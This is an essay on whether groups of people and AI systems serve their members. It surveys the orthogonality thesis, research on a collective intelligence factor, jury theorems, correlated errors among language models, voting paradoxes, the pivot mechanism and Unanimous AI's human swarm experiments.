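# Do groups of people and AI systems serve the good of their members?

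## What it means for a group to serve its members

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or judge well together. Juries, research teams, stock markets and online encyclopedias all have some of it, and in recent years AI systems have joined such groups or formed their own. The psychologists, economists, biologists and computer scientists who study collective intelligence mostly ask how well groups perform. That is a separate question from whom the performance benefits, since a group can be very good at what it does and still leave its members worse off.

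Many people have believed, for different reasons, that groups tend to serve the good of their members. Pooling judgments may cancel out individual mistakes about what is good. Votes give many interests some weight, and members can punish cheats. People who succeed or fail together may come to want the same things, and discussion may reveal what they already share. A group that needs its members' work also has to keep them willing to do it. Some people now extend this idea to machines, arguing that linking enough people through software would create a powerful intelligence that keeps human values because it consists of humans.

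### Competence and ends

Groups often outperform individuals. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Mann and Biro (2025) attribute this to a collective having more sensory information, memory, processing capacity and ways to act than one member has, though its members must coordinate and cooperate. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects older experiments that show some of how this works. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved many more. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had caught the error. Thorndike found in 1938, however, that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

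A group can use these advantages for good or harmful purposes. Better memory and error-checking help a cartel keep prices high as well as helping a relief agency find hungry people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An enormously intelligent AI could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

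Bostrom gives two reasons why a very intelligent mind might not work out what is right and then do it. First, if David Hume was right, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and some desire has to come from elsewhere. Second, even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The thesis has exceptions. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system cannot hold very complicated goals. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He was willing to extend this to committees, institutions and corporations,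 to the extent that they act like agents. Employment is one illustration, because employees use their skills for someone else's goals to earn money for their own. For this reason, people have organised the logistics of genocides and written long press releases they disagreed with.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether anything ties a group's competence to its members' good. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that possible combinations need not be easy to build. The thesis could be true even if nearly every human group served its members. But if it is true, we can't infer that a group will do its members good just because it is very capable. If groups do tend to serve their members, something other than competence must explain why.

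A group might serve its members by inheriting their motives. Bostrom suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A group of people seems more likely to keep human motives, since its members already have them. But those motives affect what the group does only through its aggregation rule, the procedure (an average, a vote, a market price) that turns members' inputs into one output. This procedure can corrupt the motives, much as copying a brain can.

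### The collective intelligence factor

The best-known measure of group competence uses a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern in a single number, general intelligence or *g*. They calculate it using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies to see whether groups have a counterpart to *g*, which they labelled *c*.

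In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer as a final test. Scores on the different tasks correlated at 0.28 on average. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation, and the next for only 18%. A group's *c* score correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence did not correlate significantly with that result. In the second study, which had 152 groups of two to five, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and the final test was an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted how well 63 people did on that problem when working alone, but members' average intelligence did not predict how well groups did on it.

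Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women in the sample read emotions better.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues later pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), and again found a general factor, *c*. The way a group worked together predicted *c* best. It mattered about twice as much as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021).

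Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that lack of effort had inflated the correlations, because a group that is not trying does badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence on single tasks and that the data did not support the effort explanation.

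The pattern of replications is harder to answer. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples, of which seven came from researchers independent of Woolley's circle. Every attempt by the circle to reproduce *c* succeeded. Every independent attempt failed, in part or completely. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Where researchers had checked *c* against outside tasks, the average correlation was 0.26, half the original figure and about the same as the 0.28 that earlier meta-analyses had reported for the plain average of members' IQs. (In the few *c* studies that measured members' IQs, the average did much worse, at 0.06.)

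The pooled analysis by Riedl and colleagues cannot settle the matter because it drew only on the team's own studies, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*. In their own experiment with 29 small groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. By November 2025, in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley were themselves describing a pool of the same size, 22 studies, with a hierarchy of three components: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Some groups are probably better than others across a range of puzzles, but it is much less certain that one number captures the difference.

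The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on the members' good, because all these researchers measured performance on tasks that the experimenters chose and scored. A high score shows only that a group is good at reaching a goal someone else set. The nearest thing to a measure of benefit in the 2010 paper is group satisfaction, and Woolley and colleagues found that it did not predict *c*. A review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, cited by Rowe and colleagues, found that the single factor held for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but split into several on tasks that involve conflict and mixed motives. This suggests that the factor is least reliable when members want different things.

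### Members, principals and outsiders

"The group" in "the group does well" can refer to several sets of people. Members make up the group and supply its inputs. Principals are the people the group acts for, and they may not belong to it. Outsiders are everyone else its actions affect.

A farmers' cooperative acts for its members. A firm acts for its owners, while employees do most of the work and gain from it through their wages. A team of AI agents that writes software acts for the user who requested it, and its members are programs. It is unsettled whether AI systems have a good of their own, so the practical questions about such a team are whether it serves the user and how it affects outsiders.

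Serving its members does not in itself make a group good. A group of builders who fix prices may serve its members faithfully at the expense of everyone who needs a house.

These systems range from simple calculations to large institutions. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the wisdom of crowds, in which somebody combines independent judgments statistically, from groups whose members interact and adjust to one another. They add that a system's goal may diverge from the objectives of the individuals in it. There are more opportunities for this divergence in systems further down the table.

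| Kind of system | How it reaches one output | Members | Usual principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of estimates | Arithmetic on separate guesses | The people guessing | Whoever asked the question |
| Vote | A count of ballots | Voters | The voters, often with people who cannot vote, such as children |
| Market price | Trades between buyers and sellers | Traders | Each trader, for himself or herself |
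| Human swarm | People steer towards an answer together online, in real time, while software weights their inputs | Participants | The participants or a paying client |
| Deliberating group | Discussion, then agreement or a vote | Jurors, citizens, committee members | The members or a wider public |
| Organisation | Roles, rules and a chain of command | Staff, or the members of a cooperative | Owners, citizens or members |
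| Mixed group | People and AI systems both contribute | People and AI systems | The people in it or their employer |
| AI team | Several AI agents with assigned roles pass work to one another | AI agents | The user or the company that runs it |

An organisation can become a group agent, with stable judgments and goals that may differ from those of every member, whereas an average has no aims beyond those of the person who computes it.

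### Whose good, and what counts as good

Even when a group's members are also its principals, "the members' good" can mean the total or the good of each. Suppose ten farms share an irrigation cooperative and are considering a dam. It would bring nine of them $2,000 a year each and flood fields that earn the tenth $10,000 a year. If money is a fair stand-in for benefit, the dam adds 9 × 2,000 − 10,000 = $8,000 a year in total. If no other plan is better, the dam is the social optimum, the option with the highest total benefit across members. It would pass a majority vote nine to one, but it would ruin the tenth farm.

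If each of the nine paid the tenth farm $1,200 a year, each of the ten would come out $800 ahead. But neither the sum nor the vote requires them to pay. So when someone reports that a group found the best option for its members, it is worth asking how the worst-off member fared and whether anyone paid compensation.

What people want can also differ from what benefits them. Members of a pension fund may want larger payouts now and regret them at eighty. Sometimes people want something harmful because they have the facts wrong, and they would stop wanting it if they were better informed. Others know about the harm and want the thing anyway, as many smokers do. Votes and prices reflect what people want. Alignment, in the sense used here, is also based on wants. It is the degree to which a system does what the people it exists to serve want, so a perfectly aligned institution could still harm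 them. But if an institution overrides people's wishes for their own good, someone has to decide what that good is, and those who decide may favour themselves. For most purposes, wants are more practical to measure than benefits, as long as nobody treats the two as the same.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that groups can serve their members. One well-run cooperative is enough to prove it, and nobody seriously disputes it.

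A stronger form of the claim is that groups tend to serve their members. Examples alone cannot support this, since anyone can list groups that served their members and groups that robbed them. Its supporters need to identify a process that would produce the tendency and give evidence that the process works outside the cases they picked.

The strongest form of the claim is that groups serve their members reliably enough to be safely given power. Judging it depends less on how groups behave on average than on how often they fail their members, how badly, and whether the members can stop them. If nine groups in ten serve their members, that may be reason enough to join a club but not to give a group control of an army. Power also changes a group, because a group that no longer needs its members' consent has lost one of the constraints on its behavior.

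That form matters most in arguments about what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in defining this as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. "Current" means the early twenty-first century, and Bostrom remarks that humanity today might already come close by the standards of the Pleistocene. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that present-day corporations resemble this kind of superintelligence more than the other two Bostrom distinguishes, which rest on speed and on quality of thought. They still fall short, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any human group so far.

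The definition covers only performance. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom wrote that a society with more collective intelligence need not be better off or even wiser, wisdom being the ability to get "the important things approximately right". A network of people and machines could therefore meet the definition while most of the people in it grew poorer or lost their say.

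## Pooling judgments about what is good for the group

In the oldest formal argument that groups serve their members, the common good is a question of fact. Suppose a village has to decide whether to build a flood wall, one answer is better for the village as a whole, and each villager is somewhat more likely to pick that answer than the other. If the village is large and the villagers make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, even though no single villager is.

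If pooling these judgments works, it supplies the missing connection between a group's competence and its members' good, because the group is using its competence to work out what is good for its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability, p, of picking the correct option, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the group grows.

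If each voter has probability p = 0.6 of being right, three voters produce a correct majority when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so they succeed 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%, because on average about 61 of them will be right and that number rarely falls to 50 or below.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting makes a group less accurate when its members are usually wrong. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time, so the group would do far better to follow one member picked at random.

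### Rousseau's general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that a people has a general will, which aims at the good its citizens share, and that an assembly can discover this will by voting. In *Rousseau's General Will*, Grofman and Feld (1988) interpreted this idea using Condorcet's jury theorem. They attributed to Rousseau the claims that a common good exists, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens honestly try to identify it. The theorem rests on the same assumptions, and it explains why an outvoted citizen might sensibly conclude that he was mistaken.

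The philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron replied to Grofman and Feld in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989). Grofman and Feld had explained Rousseau's hostility to factions by saying that people who vote as a bloc reduce the effective number of voters. Estlund thought the worse problem was that members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction rather than for the whole group. Counting their votes with everyone else's doesn't pool the voters' wisdom, because the voters are answering different questions.

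Waldron doubted that either Rousseau or Condorcet expected a voter's chance of being right (p) to be above one half. Condorcet thought voters could do worse than a coin toss because prejudice pushes people towards the wrong answer. He also thought that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, so adding voters might lower p. He proposed limiting popular votes to security, liberty and property, where personal interest informs everyone, and leaving other matters to elected representatives.

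A later objection, in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, is that for Rousseau the majority's opinion makes something the general will, rather than just being strong evidence of it. If so, the theorem doesn't apply, because there is no independent fact for the majority to be right about. That may be the better reading of Rousseau, but it doesn't help in judging whether groups serve their members, since a majority that defines the members' good can never fail them. Some questions also have answers that don't depend on the vote, such as whether a village's flood wall will hold. In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, Hawthorne makes a more modest claim that fits such cases, which is that the purpose of a ballot is at least sometimes to identify which policy will best promote the public good.

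### Averaging guesses

Many questions about the common good call for a number, such as how much grain a village should store for the winter. Here the group can average its members' guesses, and an exact identity describes the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose the village needs 100 tonnes and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. The average guess is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The variance is 600, and subtracting it from 700 gives 100, the squared error of the average guess.

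The identity always holds because deviations from a mean add up to zero. It follows that the squared error of the average guess can never exceed the average squared error of the individual guesses. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which people differ, so the average guess can still be far off if they share an error. If the three people had guessed 130, 140 and 150, the average squared error would have been about 1,667 and the variance only 67, leaving the average guess with a squared error of 1,600.

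At a livestock fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton found a case where people's errors had little in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the median guess of an ox's weight after slaughter was within 0.8% of the truth. But visitors to a livestock fair have seen many oxen, and nobody had been trying to push their guesses in one direction.

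### Errors that voters share

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their errors still aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers, learned the same concepts at school and heard the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jury will make the same mistake.

A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of pooling judgments. Suppose n judges make equally large errors, and each pair of errors has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error of their average then has the same variance as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With n = 100 and r = 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about five. Adding more judges barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is five here. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. Even so, it suggests the loss can be large.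 If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority vote of five independent voters is right about 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101.

Theorists have tried to defend Condorcet's jury theorem by treating votes as independent given everything the voters have in common, including their evidence. This makes independence believable, but it conflicts with the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong in every case. When the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conflict a fundamental tension.

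Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions, in which voters only have to be competent more often than not. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a limit. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of decisions, giving each voter a 60% chance of being right, and the wrong way in the other 20%, giving each a 40% chance. One voter is right 56% of the time. A majority of a million voters is right 80% of the time, and a majority of a billion does no better. This seems to me the most believable form of the theorem, and it makes a group's success depend heavily on whoever supplies its evidence.

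### Crowds of AI models

Shared errors are easier to measure among language models than among voters, because researchers can put the same thousand questions to every model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which works out to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with an average of 67.5% for individual models. Nine independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

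*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 15 models. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not recover that knowledge.

| Task | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
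| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | Kohli |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |

The comparison is a little unfair to the majority, since nobody can identify the best model without already having the answers. A group deciding about its own good doesn't have them, so it may be wiser to trust the majority than to guess which member is best.

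People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as four to six independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. But this comparison favours the humans, because the answers treated as correct were the ones most of them had chosen.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less able to correct each other's.

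Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all members of a group get the same question wrong, in which case voting cannot produce the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted.

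Pooling answers from copies of a single model helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounted for part of their shared error.

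These tasks all have known answers, so the researchers could see when the models were wrong together. A shared bias among models about what is good for a population would be much harder to detect.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared errors are the problem, a variety of perspectives should help. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this idea to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face or whose experience will matter, so the safest way to get enough different perspectives is to include everyone. In her account, citizens or their representatives first look for good options through discussion, then choose among them by majority vote.

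Landemore relied on Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004) for the first step. In their simulation, simple programs search a ring of numbers for the highest one. Each program has its own three step lengths, and it moves whenever one of those steps leads to a higher number. When a program gets stuck, the next one continues from the same place. Ten programs picked at random did slightly better than the ten best individual searchers, because the best ones tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

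Hong and Page also proved that a large random group of searchers beats an equally large group of the best individual searchers, if the pool they are chosen from is large enough. The proof assumes that no single searcher always finds the best spot, and that wherever one gets stuck at a worse one, some other searcher can improve on it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In the theorem, the "best" group is in effect many copies of one searcher, so it gets stuck wherever that searcher would. The random group succeeds because the assumptions guarantee that someone in it can always make progress. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion, and Thompson also found an error in its statement. She attributed the simulation's result to random selection rather than diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics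 in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's use of the theorem.

Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulation's result. But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, which he wrote with Patrick Grim and others the same year, found that the result depends on the kind of problem. In Hong and Page's version, the values around the ring are random, so skill in one place is a poor guide to skill elsewhere. Expertise matters more on less random problems.

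The AI experiments fit this more cautious view. Chen found that among models of equal quality, a varied group beat a more uniform one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy produced 6.6% less error than using teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Variety helps, but it doesn't generally make up for a large gap in ability.

Landemore's argument also relies on an assumption in Hong and Page's model, that all the searchers agree on which solutions are better. Citizens often disagree about this, and someone looking for solutions that the others consider worse doesn't help them, even if he searches in an original way.

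### Mistakes in the same direction

Some defenders of democracy admit that most voters know little but argue that this hardly matters. Suppose 90% of voters toss a coin and 10% know the right answer. The coin tosses split evenly, giving the right answer 45% of the vote. The informed voters add their 10%, so it wins with 55%. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that uninformed voters tend to lean towards the same wrong answers, so their errors don't cancel out. If 90% of voters are uninformed and 60% of those choose the wrong answer, the right one gets only 0.9 × 40% + 10% = 46% of the vote and loses, even when every informed voter chooses it. Caplan tested whether voters lean this way with a 1996 survey in which 1,510 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. The public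 was much more suspicious of markets and foreign trade than the economists were, more worried about technology destroying jobs, and gloomier about the future. Differences in income, job security and political views explained only part of the gap.

Caplan's explanation is that a voter's false beliefs have almost no consequences for that voter. Someone who misjudges a used car loses money, but a single vote almost never changes an election, so a voter can keep a comforting belief about trade without being worse off for it. If that is right, neither adding voters nor making each one care more about the country will help.

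The weakest part of Caplan's argument is its use of economists' views as the standard for judging the public's. Economists share textbooks, teachers and often political assumptions, and common causes like these produce correlated errors. When economists and the public disagree, the public may occasionally be right. Still, Caplan's argument doesn't depend on economists being right about everything. The miracle of aggregation requires errors to cancel out almost perfectly, and a large, consistent gap between two groups means that at least one of them is making errors that don't cancel out.

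### Which question do voters answer?

Condorcet's theorem also requires voters to judge what is good for the whole group, but many people assume that voters judge what is good for themselves.

Early survey research suggested that personal stakes were not the main influence on Americans' political views and votes. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, David Sears and colleagues (1980) found that having a personal stake in unemployment, health insurance, school busing or crime poorly predicted people's views on the issue. Ideology, party loyalty and racial attitudes predicted those views much better. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, found that people's votes followed their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances.

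This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gerald Kramer pointed out in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited* (1983) that most changes in a household's income have nothing to do with the government, so even a selfish voter would ignore them. And since all voters in a given year live in the same national economy, differences in how they rate it partly reflect which party they already like. In *Digging into the Pocketbook* (2017), Andrew Healy, Mikael Persson and Erik Snowberg matched a Swedish election survey to official income records. Voters who seemed from the survey to be voting on the national economy were influenced just as much by their own finances.

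Self-interest also shows more clearly when the stakes are large and obvious. When California voted on capping property taxes in 1978, homeowners supported the cap more than renters did. Voters appear to answer a mixture of the two questions, and the mixture changes with the issue. Concern for the nation also isn't always concern for everyone in it. In the 1980 study, racial attitudes were among the predictors of people's views.

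When voters each judge only what is good for themselves, the majority can still tend to find what is good for most, as in jury theorems discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It does so less reliably than when voters judge the common good. Suppose a measure would benefit 61 of 101 voters, and each judges his or her own interest correctly with probability 0.6. The expected number of votes in favour is 61 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52.6, and the measure passes only about two times in three. If all 101 judged the common good with the same accuracy, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

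What is good for most can also be very bad for the rest. Even if all ten farmers in the irrigation cooperative described earlier judged their own interests perfectly, their vote would still flood the tenth farm.

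## Choosing among conflicting interests by vote or by swarm

Suppose the dam would cost the tenth farm $30,000 a year rather than $10,000. The ten farms together would then be $12,000 a year worse off, but the vote would still go nine to one in favour. Pooling more judgments wouldn't help, because the farmers want different things and one of them has far more at stake than the others. Such a group needs a way to weigh its members' interests against each other, and economists have proved that every way of doing so has limits.

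### What ranked ballots leave out

Suppose three people rank three fruits. The first ranks them apple, orange, grape; the second orange, grape, apple; and the third grape, apple, orange. Two of the three prefer apple to orange, two prefer orange to grape, and two prefer grape to apple. Majority votes on each pair form a cycle, so they don't produce a group ranking.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and he set two conditions. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place the preferred option higher. The group's ordering of any two options must also depend only on how voters order those two. Arrow showed that the only rules meeting both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always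 follows one particular voter's preferences.

*Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018) gives an example in which a group must choose one fruit, and the choice determines how much money each member earns. Half the members (A) have one set of payouts and half (B) have another.

| Fruit | Each A earns | Each B earns | One A and one B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 20 cents | 5 cents | 25 cents |
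| Orange | 5 cents | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| Grape | 0 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |

Apple is the social optimum, but B likes it least. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, apple and orange tie. A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. With one A and one B, apple gets 2 points, orange 3 and grape 1, so orange wins and the pair earns 5 cents less than it would have with apple.

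Having grape on the ballot decides this result, even though everyone prefers orange to grape. Without it, apple and orange would tie again. Arrow's second condition rules out this kind of interference from a third option.

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another, so counting the ballots differently wouldn't solve the problem. If apple paid A only 6 cents, A would submit the same ranking, but apple's total would fall to 11 cents and orange would become the social optimum. Because the ballots are identical in both cases but the best fruit is different, any rule based on rankings alone must get at least one case wrong.

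Voters can also have a reason to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If three or more options can win, then under every such rule except a dictatorship, some voter in some situation will get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

The fruit example is one of these situations. Suppose one A and one B vote by Borda count, with ties going to the fruit that comes first in the alphabet. If both vote honestly, orange wins and A earns 5 cents. If A falsely ranks orange last, all three fruits get two points, apple wins the tie, and A earns 20 cents. But if B expects this and ranks grape first, grape wins and together they earn 10 cents, the lowest total available.

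### Making people pay for changing the result

A group could instead ask its members how much each option is worth to them and add up the answers. Without a penalty, B would greatly exaggerate the value of orange. The economist Edward Clarke proposed a remedy in 1971, now known as the pivot mechanism. Each member reports a value for every option, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. Any member whose report changes the result then pays an amount equal to the total value the others lose from that change.

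In a group of one A and one B, apple wins and B earns 5 cents. Without A, B would choose orange and earn 15. A has therefore cost B 10 cents, and pays that amount out of the 20 cents A earns from apple. B doesn't change the result, so B pays nothing.

A can't reduce this payment by reporting a lower value, because the amount depends only on B's values. If A's report were low enough to make orange win, A would pay nothing but earn only 5 cents, instead of the 10 cents left after the payment when apple wins. B can't gain by exaggerating either. To make orange win, B would have to claim that orange is worth more than 20 cents. B would then earn 15 cents and pay the 15 cents that the switch costs A, ending up with nothing instead of the 5 cents from apple.

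This works in general because each member ends up with:

own value of the chosen option + others' reported values of it − the most the others could have had without this member

The last term doesn't depend on the member's report. The member therefore does best when the group maximises the sum of the first two terms, and an honest report makes the group do that.

Keeping B honest costs the pair money, because A's payment must not go to B. If it did, B could gain by claiming that orange is worth 19 cents. Apple would still win, 25 to 24, but A would owe 14 cents and B would finish with 19. If the money goes to an outsider, A and B keep only 15 cents between them, less than the 20 they would have had with orange. If they trusted each other's figures, A could just give B 12 cents for accepting apple, and both would do better than with orange.

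The payments shrink as the group grows. With ten As and ten Bs, no single member changes the result, so apple wins and nobody pays. But members can then collude. If two of the Bs each claim that orange is worth $10, orange wins by so much that neither claim alone changes the result, so neither B pays. Payments in money also give rich members more influence, because they can afford to report high values for things they care about only a little.

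### How a human swarm works

Louis Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI in 2014 to sell the human swarm, a different way of combining preferences that loosely imitates how scout bees choose a new home for their colony.

Each participant sees the same screen, with a round puck in the middle and the possible answers around it. With a mouse or finger, each participant moves a small magnet that pulls the puck. The magnet's position sets the direction of the pull, and the pull gets stronger the closer the magnet is to the puck's edge. The software combines all the pulls to move the puck. Everyone can see it moving and can change the direction of their pull at any time. Because the puck keeps moving, anyone who stops adjusting their magnet gradually loses influence. The group has its answer when the puck reaches one of the options.

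The software also changes how much each person counts. According to *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms* (Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer), the software infers each participant's conviction from their behavior over time and continually adjusts the strength of their magnet to match.

In the study, ten groups of just over 20 people rated how important various school subjects are, first alone in a survey and then together as a swarm. A swarm took 19 seconds on average to settle on a rating. Participants spent about 80% of the time pulling for their first choice, but 44% of them switched at least once, usually towards the middle of the group. Swarming also raised the ratings by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with the survey. Nobody knows how important each subject truly is, so there is no way to tell whether the higher ratings were better.

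### The fruit experiment

Human swarms could in principle do better than ranked ballots, because people with more at stake can pull harder and people who care less can give way. Rosenberg and Willcox tested this with 170 people in seven groups and 100 questions like the fruit example. They split each group into two parts with conflicting payouts of 0 to 25 cents. Participants knew only their own payouts. If a swarm failed to agree within 60 seconds, it got a second try, and if that failed too, nobody earned anything.

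The swarms chose the social optimum 82% of the time. Rosenberg and Willcox compared this with plurality voting, a Borda count and a Condorcet method, which scores each option by its wins minus its losses in head-to-head votes.

| Method | Chose the optimum | Chose another fruit | Tied | Optimum after splitting ties | Payout below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 35% | 10% | 55% | 62.5% | 11.5% |
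| Condorcet | 49% | 27% | 24% | 60.3% | 10.3% |
| Borda | 52% | 33% | 15% | 58.3% | 10.6% |
| Human swarm | 82% | – | – | 82% | 4.7% |

Rosenberg and Willcox calculated the votes instead of holding them, assuming that people would have ranked the fruits honestly by their own payouts. The people in the swarms could watch each other and change their minds, and they stood to lose everything if they didn't agree. That gave anyone with an acceptable second choice a good reason to compromise. Real voters might compromise too if they could see a running count and faced the same threat.

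Ties account for some of the difference. Rosenberg and Willcox gave a method half credit when it produced a tie that included the optimal fruit. On the 45% of questions where plurality voting produced a clear winner, it was right 78% of the time, close to the swarms' 82%. Those questions may have been easier, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Ties don't explain the Borda count's low accuracy, since it was right on only 61% of the questions where it had a clear winner.

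The 82% also makes the swarms' advantage look bigger than it was in money. Swarms earned about 95% of the maximum on average, compared with just under 90% for the best voting method. The maximum is a total for the whole group, so a swarm that chose apple in the example would count as a success, although B would have earned three times as much from orange. Rosenberg and Willcox give average payouts for whole groups and don't say how the losing side fared.

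Both authors worked for Unanimous AI, which sells the method, and the company's press release, *New Study Shows that Swarming is Superior to Voting*, presented the result as a general victory over voting. To its credit, the company has published the data from the fruit experiment, so outsiders can check the analysis. The result probably holds for people choosing fruit for a few cents. A fairer test would compare swarms with a method that also measures strength of preference. For example, asking people for their payouts and adding them up would find the optimum every time if they told the truth.

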